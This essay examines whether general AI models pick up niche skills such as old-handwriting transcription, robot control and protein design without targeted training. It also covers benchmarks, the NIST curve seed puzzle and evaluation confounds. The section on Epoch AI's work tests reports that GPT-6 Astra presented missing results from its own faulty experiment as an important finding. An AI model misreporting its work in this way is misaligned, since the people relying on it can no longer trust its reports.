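General models now read 18th- and 19th-century English handwriting better than software built for the job. Few people other than historians, archivists and genealogists need this done, and it is the best-documented case of a skill that appeared without any laboratory announcing it as a target. Similar claims about cryptography, robotics and protein design are more spectacular, but all three fields are closer to work that a laboratory was already doing.

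### Historical handwriting

For about a decade, historians who wanted a computer to read old letters have mostly used Transkribus, a program run by a cooperative of more than 150 universities and archives. After training on one person's handwriting, it gets 85% to 95% of the words right, according to *Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024). On unfamiliar handwriting, it typically gets only 50% to 75% right.

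Training the program to read a new person's handwriting takes at least 75 perfectly transcribed pages. That is worth doing for a politician who left thousands of letters, but not for each writer in a box of letters by thirty different people. Nearly every writer in the archives left too few pages to justify the work.

Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, and his colleagues built a test that resembles such a box. It has 50 pages and 9,911 words, written in English between 1761 and 1827 in 33 hands. The pages include letters, diaries and legal documents, mostly about the North American fur trade. Some images came from microfilm, and 11 were snapshots taken with a phone or similar device. The team ran all the pages ten times through Transkribus and three general models. They gave the general models a short instruction but no examples or tuning.

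The team used its own unpublished photographs because the general models' training data probably included the well-known collections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has a safeguard against reproducing its training data, which blocked nearly every document the team tried from such collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. Error rates were far lower on documents that were probably in the models' training data than on the team's private set.

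The usual measure of accuracy is

character error rate = (wrong + missing + extra characters) / characters in the correct text

The word error rate is the same calculation applied to words, and it is higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. The strict version counts every difference from the original. The modified version ignores capitals, punctuation and corrected spelling, so a model isn't penalised for writing "employed" instead of "employ'd".

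The table combines the 2024 results with later ones from two 2025 pieces by Humphries. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results come from *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, and the other later results come from *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| System | Year of test | Strict, characters | Strict, words | Modified, characters | Modified, words |
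|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus, older model | 2024 | 10.3 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 17.4 |
| Transkribus, best model | 2024 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 8.5 | 18.8 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 7.3 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 10.45 | 15.65 | 7.47 | 9.88 |
| OpenAI model | 2025 | 16.81 | 23.51 | 11.9 | 16.09 |
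| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | About 4 | About 11 | About 2 | About 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.28 | 9.03 | 2.53 | 4.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.67 | 4.42 | 0.69 | 1.33 |

Small differences between years mean little, because the later tests ignored some formatting differences, such as the style of quotation marks. In 2024, only Claude beat the best version of Transkribus on every measure. But the general models were already more useful for correcting a first draft, whether their own or one from Transkribus, which brought the lowest error rates down to 1.8% of characters and 3.5% of words.

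In late 2025, on a test page of about 200 words, Transkribus got about 39 words wrong by the strict measure and Gemini 3 Pro about 9, mostly through errors such as reading a comma as a full stop. Transkribus can reach a character error rate of about 3% when given dozens of sample pages from one writer, but Gemini did better than that on 33 writers without any samples. Gemini also cost about one cent a page, compared with 27 cents for Transkribus in 2024 and $6 to $12 for a professional transcriber. An organ technician who finds a Victorian builder's notebook in a church may now be able to get a usable transcript for about a dollar per hundred pages.

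Humphries describes Gemini 3's accuracy as expert human level, but no human took the same test. His human benchmark comes from a 1980s study in which experienced typists got 0.95% of characters wrong and novices 3.2%. Gemini's strict error rate falls between the two. But the typists were copying typed text, which is much easier than reading a faded letter, so the comparison probably understates how well Gemini did.

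### Did anyone target old handwriting?

No AI company has said that it trained a model to read historical documents, and the market is small. The test pages had never been online, so the models probably had not trained on them. But Gemini's refusals suggest that its training data incidentally included images or transcriptions from several large archives. AI companies probably also trained models on related tasks, because businesses want models that can read forms, receipts and scanned contracts. Humphries attributes much of the progress before Gemini 3 to better image processing and training data.

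He attributes the overall trend to scale. Each new generation of Gemini cut the error rates by more than half, and he expects general methods with more computing power to keep beating specialised ones. But scale doesn't fully explain the other developers' results. The OpenAI model tested in 2025 did worse than GPT-4o had done a year earlier, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more characters wrong than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General capability rose over that year, so if it were all that mattered, these scores should have improved too. Google evidently did something the others had not, perhaps with images, that improved the transcription of old handwriting.

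Humphries also found that Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models all transcribed best when he set them to reason as little as possible. Gemini's scores were up to 75% better at its minimum setting than at higher ones. Long reasoning is the skill that laboratories have spent most on building through reinforcement learning, but here it made transcription worse, so the gains probably came from pretraining and better vision.

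Reasoning mattered more in a harder test. Humphries photographed a 1750s ledger kept by a merchant in Albany, New York, which had sat miscatalogued in an archive for almost 200 years. One entry records a loaf of sugar with the figures "14 5", a price of 1 shilling 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings 1 penny. Dividing the total of 229 pence by the price of 16 pence gives 14.3125 pounds, or 14 pounds 5 ounces. To work this out, a reader has to know that merchants sold sugar in loaves but priced it by weight, and then convert units in two old systems, one for money and one for weight.

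In Humphries's *The Sugar Loaf Test* (2025), Gemini 3 gave the right weight in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 could not read the page well enough to try. Humphries and Leddy then wrote a new ledger in an invented currency, with a price, quantity or total missing from each entry, and Gemini again did far better than the others. Much of its lead came from reading the page better, since GPT-5.1 had most of the skill needed to interpret the ledger. Given the invented ledger as typed text, GPT-5.1 worked out the currency and five of the six missing values, though it still did not recognize that the sugar was sold by weight.

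### Where the handwriting result stops

All 50 documents are in English, and most come from a single trade. They don't directly test how well a model reads handwritten Yiddish, for example, which people wrote in a cursive form of the Hebrew alphabet. Models also have far less transcribed Yiddish handwriting to learn from.

Tests on other material were less favourable to general models. Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, found that the models did best on modern handwriting and on English, and that neither they nor Transkribus was consistently better. These results predate Gemini 3. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) combines specialised handwriting software with a language model for the heavily abbreviated Latin of medieval English court rolls, which suggests that a general model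 alone was not yet enough for this material in mid-2025.

One reader replied to Humphries that Gemini 3 did extraordinarily well on clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese handwriting, but still had trouble with difficult handwriting in any language. Another reported that it sometimes skipped whole lines and substituted words, errors Humphries had not found in his own tests. Skipped lines are a serious problem for historians because they can't tell from a fluent transcript that anything is missing.

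Old handwriting in English therefore fits the weak spillover view well. Progress was fast in a field that shares a language with most of the training data and an alphabet with millions of scanned forms. This progress is much weaker evidence about scripts with neither advantage.

### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Websites often prove their identity with digital signatures based on an elliptic curve, an equation whose points combine in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for this purpose. Part of each equation came from a number called a seed, which was scrambled by a step called a hash so that nobody could choose the equation directly. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. A designer who knew of a rare kind of weak curve could have tried different seeds until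 one produced such a curve, and some people suspected the agency of doing this.

The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an agency employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had then forgotten the wording. Searchers tried many such phrases without success. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the original wording.

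In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, explains the steps. Claude started from the guess that the programmer had used one of the ordinary random number generators supplied with programming tools in the 1990s. Such a generator keeps a hidden number, its state, and updates it with a simple formula:

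new state = (*a* × old state + *c*) mod 2⁴⁸

Here *a* and *c* are fixed, and "mod 2⁴⁸" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2⁴⁸. The generator outputs part of each state.

Claude wrote a program to look for traces of these generators in the seeds. In some seeds, every block of 32 bits began with a zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases. One common generator always produces this pattern because it outputs only 31 bits at a time. Other seeds preserved less of each output, so Claude used lattice reduction, a standard method for recovering a hidden state from fragments. The formula can be run backwards, so Claude worked back from each state to the starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

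The seed for P-256, the most important of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds. He concludes that choosing among clock times would have given the agency far too little freedom to plant the kind of backdoor its critics had described. For unknown reasons, the agency skipped about half of the candidates that would have worked.

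Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so Claude can't have memorised it, and anyone can check it exactly. The evidence that nobody targeted the skill is much weaker. Anthropic had already used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods, and it was working hard on computer security in general. Recovering a generator's state from partial output is also a familiar exercise with a textbook solution. Claude therefore had at least related training for cryptography, and quite possibly field training.

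The less familiar part was working out what a busy programmer would have done in 1997. The comparison with people is uneven here because the human searchers had followed Solinas's own recollection, which was wrong, and the prompt didn't steer Claude towards it. This is also a single success, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have announced a failure, so the result doesn't show how often Claude would solve historical puzzles of this kind.

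### Controlling a robot

Most robot-control systems that use language models are general models with a lot of extra training. In 2023, for example, Google took a model that could interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting system could turn a camera image and an instruction directly into gripper movements.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could also control robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that it was briefly the top-rated system on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built for robots by Physical Intelligence and the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier general models had mostly given high-level instructions for another program to carry out, whereas Astra specified the exact positions the gripper should move to. But it stopped for seconds at a time to work out its next move,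 which is too slow for most jobs.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a more complicated machine in November. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and task details.

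GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. The results varied widely by task. Astra always succeeded at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. But no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack. Pulling a soft metal pipe out of an organ without denting it is more like loading the dishwasher than playing the toy piano.

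In an index from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control models, general language models rank first and second, ahead of every specialised system (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026). Tests on physical robots show fast progress from a low starting point. The robotics company XDOF has a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, as 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

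The case for spillover rests mainly on the September results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the best available at computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but the list doesn't include robots. The announcement also shows three-dimensional models of a circuit board and a car transmission, and Williams writes that this jump in spatial reasoning led people to try Astra on robots. Training a model to click on the right point of a screen and to build objects in design software could plausibly help it place a gripper, which would be spillover from related training.

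However, OpenAI had a separate robotics team until November 2026, when it moved the researchers into its main divisions, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026). The team may have contributed data to Astra. The improvement between September and November is even harder to interpret, because by then videos of Astra controlling robots had spread widely and OpenAI had an obvious reason to train Astra for this. Because the robotics researchers now work on general models, OpenAI's future results in robotics will be poor evidence of spillover.

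### Designing proteins

Biologists often want a new protein that attaches to a chosen target, for instance to block a molecule involved in a disease. They usually design such proteins with specialised models trained on the sequences and structures of known proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI showed that its general models can do some of this work by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding across five targets.

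About 11% of the protein designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is useful because a biologist can test many designs at once and needs only a few to work. If the rate held for a new target, 50 designs would yield five or six proteins that bind.

Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the experiment doesn't compare general and specialised systems or show how well GPT-6.2 would have done alone. It looks more like the work on the medieval court rolls, where the general model was one part of a workflow, than like Gemini 3 reading a letter unaided.

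Protein design is also a poor candidate for an untargeted field, and of the four skills it adds least to the case for spillover. Drug discovery is lucrative, and OpenAI already advertised science as one of GPT-6 Astra's strengths. Published research on proteins is plentiful, so even a company with no interest in biology would have included much of it in pretraining. If OpenAI's training included practice problems in molecular biology, skill at protein design would be an expected result.

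### What people use AI for

These four cases are known because someone tested them. People also use general models for thousands of tasks that nobody has tested. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. Only 4.2% of the messages were about programming. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

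Anthropic's customers are more technical. Its Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 36% of conversations with Claude concerned computing and mathematical work, so almost two-thirds were about other subjects. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and the shares may have shifted as AI agents took on more office work.

Neither figure measures use in niches. Laboratories plainly want their models to draft emails and answer common medical questions well, even though these tasks aren't programming. A small field wouldn't be visible within a category such as practical guidance. It could still produce many questions, because ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025. If one message in ten million was about a pipe organ, that would be 1,800 a week.

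Those 1,800 messages would show that people want help with organs, but not that they get it. Asking takes almost no effort, so it's worth trying even if the chance of a good answer is small, particularly for someone whose nearest organ technician is 200 miles away. People also can't always tell good advice from bad. A historian can check a transcript against the photograph, but a churchwarden who reads that damp has swollen a wooden part would have to open the organ to find out. The data would look the same whether the advice fixed the fault or the churchwarden gave up and called a professional.

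A usage survey could measure competence if it followed up a sample of conversations and recorded what happened next. Without that, it mainly helps predict which fields will stay untargeted. A company that sees demand growing in a field has a reason to start training for it, and if it does, later success there would no longer count as spillover.

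## Where has general progress not arrived?

General models still do badly where they have seen very little data and where nobody can easily grade the work. These failures are the best evidence for the investment view, but they go out of date quickly. In July 2026, for example, leading models did not improve at an obscure board game however often they played it, but a few months later three newer models did.

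A failure supports the investment view only if a lack of investment caused it. The table sorts the known failures by their most likely cause.

| Cause of failure | What it would look like in organ repair | How far the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no data | One firm built a rare switching system and published nothing about it | Still very wide in tests of models from early 2026 |
| Plenty of advice but no record of the work | Handbooks explain how to adjust a pipe, but nobody has logged each step of doing it | Mostly closed in one computer game at normal difficulty |
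| No reliable way to check the result | Two good builders disagree about how the pipes should sound | Still open |
| Poor perception | The model can't tell from a recording which pipe is sounding | Much smaller for computer screens, still wide for delicate physical work |
| Missing local context | Only the churchwarden knows that the north wall gets damp every spring | Starting to close |

### Programming languages with no practical use

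Programmers have invented many esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles. No company earns anything from a model that can write them, and models have little text to learn them from. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in each of five such languages. All five languages can in principle compute anything Python can.

| Language | How it works | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score |
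|---|---|---|---|
| Python | An ordinary, widely used language | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them by one | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and the program can run across it in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Everything consists of functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
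| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and its dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

Adding two numbers takes one plus sign in Python, but in Brainfuck it takes a loop, `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from a memory cell and adds one to its neighbour until the first cell reaches zero. A program counted as a success only if it gave exactly the right output on six hidden tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best score, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. All nine were among the 20 easiest, which include adding two numbers and counting characters.

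Extra help made little difference. Every prompt already contained the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average, which could easily be chance. Allowing eight attempts at each problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 5.0% to 8.8%, but no model solved any of the 60 harder problems that way. The most useful help was an interpreter, which runs the code and reports what went wrong. GPT-5.4 reached its 11.2% with up to five rounds of this feedback. Adding a second model to comment on the errors brought no further improvement.

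The models failed in different ways in different languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that the interpreter accepted. It often chose a sensible method but made mistakes such as stopping one memory cell too early. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and never ran. For example, its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters.

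This is good evidence against the strong spillover view. The models could work out how to solve every problem and were given the rules of the language, but they could rarely use those rules to write a solution. Spillover seems to depend on similarity here too. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier experiment with Pyth, a condensed language based on Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

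But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because the scores don't follow the amount of data. Models did best in Befunge-98, though it has less than a twentieth as many projects as Brainfuck. They also did better in Shakespeare than in Whitespace, though Whitespace has about 11 times as many projects. The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and people find them hard too. A niche with little data but ordinary logic, such as the wiring of a rare organ, might be much easier.

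The models also worked under tighter limits than in normal use. They could not write helper programs. With a sandbox like the one Cheng and colleagues used, a model could draft a Whitespace program in readable symbols, then use a few lines of Python to convert them into spaces and tabs. Each response was also limited to 32,000 tokens. If that limit included private reasoning, some models may have reached it before finishing their answers. All five models predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest models can do with a full set of tools.

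### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost no Kalamang text exists online, but a linguist has written a detailed grammar of the language. Researchers gave language models this book in the prompt and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models partly succeeded, which looked like an impressive case of a general model learning a new skill from a manual.

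*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible by separating the linguist's explanations from the example sentences. An explanation might describe how the ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager". An example gives a Kalamang sentence with its English translation, such as "He gathered the village people."

Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which have millions of speakers but relatively little training text. A conventional translation program, tuned on the same kind of sentence pairs, did about as well as the language model given the book. Grammatical information was more useful for linguists' tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is correctly formed.

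The models in this experiment are now two years old, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models translate Kalamang. It is still interesting that they learned mainly from example translations rather than grammatical explanations, because documentation alone also achieved very little with esoteric languages. If newer models have the same weakness, an organ technician would do better to give the model a hundred past faults with their causes than a chapter on how organs work. Examples helped more with Kalamang than with the esoteric languages, probably because a whole grammar contains far more sentence pairs than the three programs provided for Brainfuck.

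Small languages are at a further disadvantage because a model can't work out a missing word, such as the Kalamang for "village", by general reasoning. With organ repair, it can work out some of what it doesn't know from physics. General progress can help a model make better use of the text it has, but somebody still has to record the words. The same limit applies to handwritten Yiddish.

### Reed's board games

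Reed's claims about games describe a different obstacle, since advice on how to play them is plentiful online. He wrote in May 2026 that an AI able to outscore Stanford law graduates in the bar exam would also consistently lose at tic-tac-toe, but he gives no test for this. If he was right, the reason was not a lack of data or investment, because the game is tiny and its perfect strategy is widely known. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. Any model that can write and run a simple program can check them all and never lose, so the claim could only apply to a model playing unaided.

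Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November. He still found important areas where it falls well behind people, but its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). This makes it less likely that the model regularly loses at tic-tac-toe, though he did not test games.

Dominion is a better example for Reed. Players buy cards to build a deck during the game, and the ten kinds of card on sale change from game to game, so a memorised plan is of limited use.

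Reed's claim that Claude writes about Dominion better than it plays rests on informal experience, and models have since improved greatly at Slay the Spire, a single-player computer game in which the player also builds a deck of cards, here to fight monsters. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in about six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of attempts at normal difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but only 17% at the highest, where top human players win an estimated 85%.

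Slay the Spire has been out for nearly a decade, so models have been trained on a great deal of text about it. Epoch AI therefore tested them on the sequel too, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of attempts at the highest difficulty, against about 95% for top players. The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, so Astra's win rates in the two games are not directly comparable. But Astra trailed top players by 68 percentage points in the old game and 60 in the new one. If most of its skill had come from training on text about the old game, it should have fallen further behind in the new one.

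*GameBench* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on obscure games, chosen because the researchers knew of no published strategy guides for them. Neither model matched human players, and in the worst case GPT-4 did worse than random play.

Reed was therefore probably right that advice alone doesn't produce skilled play, but wrong if he expected the gap to last. It is less clear how the gap closed, because Slay the Spire requires a model to operate a computer for hours, a skill laboratories have spent heavily to train, and they may have trained models on computer games as well. Unlike Epoch AI's test, Dominion also has human opponents who respond to the model's strategy.

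### Research and design at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that in November 2026 none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the requirements on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The two score about the same on Epoch's general capability index, so the index would not have predicted which did better at Epoch's work.

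An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and study design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much context as a new employee would, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Graders then checked the result against a list of requirements they would apply to a person's work.

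*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the October failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work in, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better at programming and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

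"None on any task" overstates how badly the models did, because a model fails a task if it misses even one requirement. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | About 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the share of tasks finished acceptably should still stay near zero while models improve a great deal, and then rise quickly. A forecaster who watched only that share would see no progress until shortly before a model could take over the work.

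Epoch AI drops tasks once models can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A score of zero on the remaining tasks therefore doesn't mean models can do none of Epoch's work. In the November trial, two Claude models also matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre.

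In November, models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Laboratories badly want models that can do research, so these failures again point to the difficulty of checking results rather than a lack of investment. Models' preference for their own work could slow progress, because developers who can't afford human graders often use a model to score open-ended tasks. If the grader can't recognise better work, RL will reward the wrong things.

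### Seeing, hearing and handling things

Some failures come from poor perception. Inaccurate mouse clicks once caused most of the failures in tests of computer use. GPT-6 Astra can now play whole games of Slay the Spire by clicking. Perception of screens has improved greatly, but much of that improvement came from practice copies of websites and office programs that laboratories bought.

Paid freelance work covers a wider range of fields, including architecture, three-dimensional design, video and sound. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, gives AI agents real freelance projects and has people compare the results with a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the AI's work was at least as good in 2.5% of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, roughly double the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. These projects require taste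 and planning as well as perception, so better perception alone can't explain the rise. Laboratories have also begun buying practice material in design and music, so some of these fields are now targeted.

The gap is wider for physical work. In the robot tests, models that could play a toy piano still couldn't load a dishwasher. An organ technician can expect good help from AI with a wiring diagram long before a robot can lift out a pipe.

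### What only insiders know

The last common cause is that models lack local context, which they have to learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel argued that progress would be slow largely because models can't do this.

Epoch AI built a test of whether a model's scores rise as it repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game in which players explore a wilderness. The model takes notes that it can use in later games. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and that it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak spatial reasoning matters little.

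In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models improve at the game by playing it. Leading models showed no improvement over 30 games and scored far below expert players. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarizing that researcher's work, reports that by October GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Spotting such a card is good play, but a model can do it by reading the cards carefully, without learning from earlier games.

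More direct evidence comes from Ou's later paper, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Companies probably didn't buy practice tasks for this particular game, so the improvement looks like general progress reaching an untargeted field. However, laboratories may well have deliberately trained the general habit of taking notes and using them later, because it is valuable in every office.

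Even so, a board game is an easy test of learning on the job. Its rules are fixed and written down, every game ends with a score, and a model can play ten games in a row. A technician may visit the same church organ twice a year, and it could take several winters to find out whether moving a heater cured the damp. A model that learns well from ten games could learn as well from those visits only if the church kept good notes.

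## How can an outsider tell whether a skill was trained for?

An outsider usually can't be sure, because AI companies keep most of their training data secret. A skill that looks like spillover may come from examples that a company collected on purpose and never mentioned. Outsiders can rule out some explanations by studying scores, comparing models and reading what developers disclose, but they can rarely prove that nobody targeted the skill.

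### A language model that played chess

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continued whatever text it received instead of chatting. Hobbyists soon discovered that it played good chess. They typed in the moves of a game in standard notation, and the model supplied the next one. They estimated its Elo chess rating at roughly 1,750 to 1,800, about the level of a good club player. OpenAI had not advertised it as a chess program, and its chat models of the time played much worse.

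The model can't simply have been repeating games it had seen, because most chess games reach a previously unrecorded position before they are half over. Its skill therefore looked like spillover, in which a program built to predict text had incidentally learned chess.

Three months later, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper about whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. In an appendix, they mentioned that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, and that OpenAI had kept only games by players rated 1,800 or higher.

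That remark was about GPT-4, and OpenAI did not say whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had learned from the same games. It probably had, since OpenAI released both models within a few months of each other and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's playing strength was close to the cutoff. If so, OpenAI had gathered chess games and removed those played by weak players. A model that predicts the next move imitates the players in its data, so removing weak players should make it stronger. Filtering the games this way is targeting, though it takes much less work than building an RL environment for chess.

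Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the selection mattered. The web contains millions of chess games, and a model trained on an unfiltered sample would have learned something from them too. Good play in new positions showed that the skill was real, but not where it came from. A better test would have been to try other board games with written notation, such as draughts. If the model played chess well but draughts very badly, that would have pointed to chess data, whereas similar strength at both would have pointed to something more general.

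### Practice at the kind of task on the test

A company can also raise a model's score without leaking any test questions, by training it on the kind of task the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Some developers add questions with worked answers to their pretraining data. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark scores to choose among many mixtures of data, so they may have trained those models for the tests indirectly.

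The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained later, because developers began to describe such practices at around that time. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

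Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and *α* is how fast they rise after that. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same computing power. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A forecaster could easily have taken these leads for general progress in knowledge and reasoning.

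Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and some that had scored no better than chance gained ten points or more. The newer models' lead almost disappeared on both tests, and what remained was not statistically significant. Most of that lead had apparently come from earlier practice of the same kind.

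Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave practice to copies of the older models and found a gap of about the same size between the copies and the originals. Giving both groups more practice closed it again. In the second, the researchers took two other benchmarks, on which newer models had shown no special lead, and rewrote them as multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU. The newer models then pulled ahead. Since the underlying questions had not changed, the newer models were probably better at multiple choice and had not memorised the answers.

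The same adjustment made the emergence of new abilities look less sudden. On some tests, small models do no better than chance, and scores rise only above a certain size, as if larger models had gained a new ability. With more practice on the task, smaller models also scored above chance, and the threshold gradually disappeared. Part of what had looked like a new ability in large models was something small models could learn with some training.

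An outsider can test for this by training two models on the same practice cases and comparing how much they improve. Suppose each model diagnoses 40% of a set of organ faults before training on 500 practice cases. If one then rises to 43% and the other to 65%, the first had probably already practised something similar. The result isn't conclusive, because the first model may instead have reached the limit of what it can learn.

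The test also requires permission to train the model and enough practice material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that a fair comparison takes substantial tuning, and that private training data may be hard to correct for. Nobody has 100,000 practice questions about pipe organs, but secret targeting is unlikely in a niche like that. It is a much more serious concern in fields that are valuable and easy to score, such as computer security.

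### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in scores came from the way researchers had scored the tests. People often take such a jump instead as a sign that an ability emerged unplanned or that a company paid for it.

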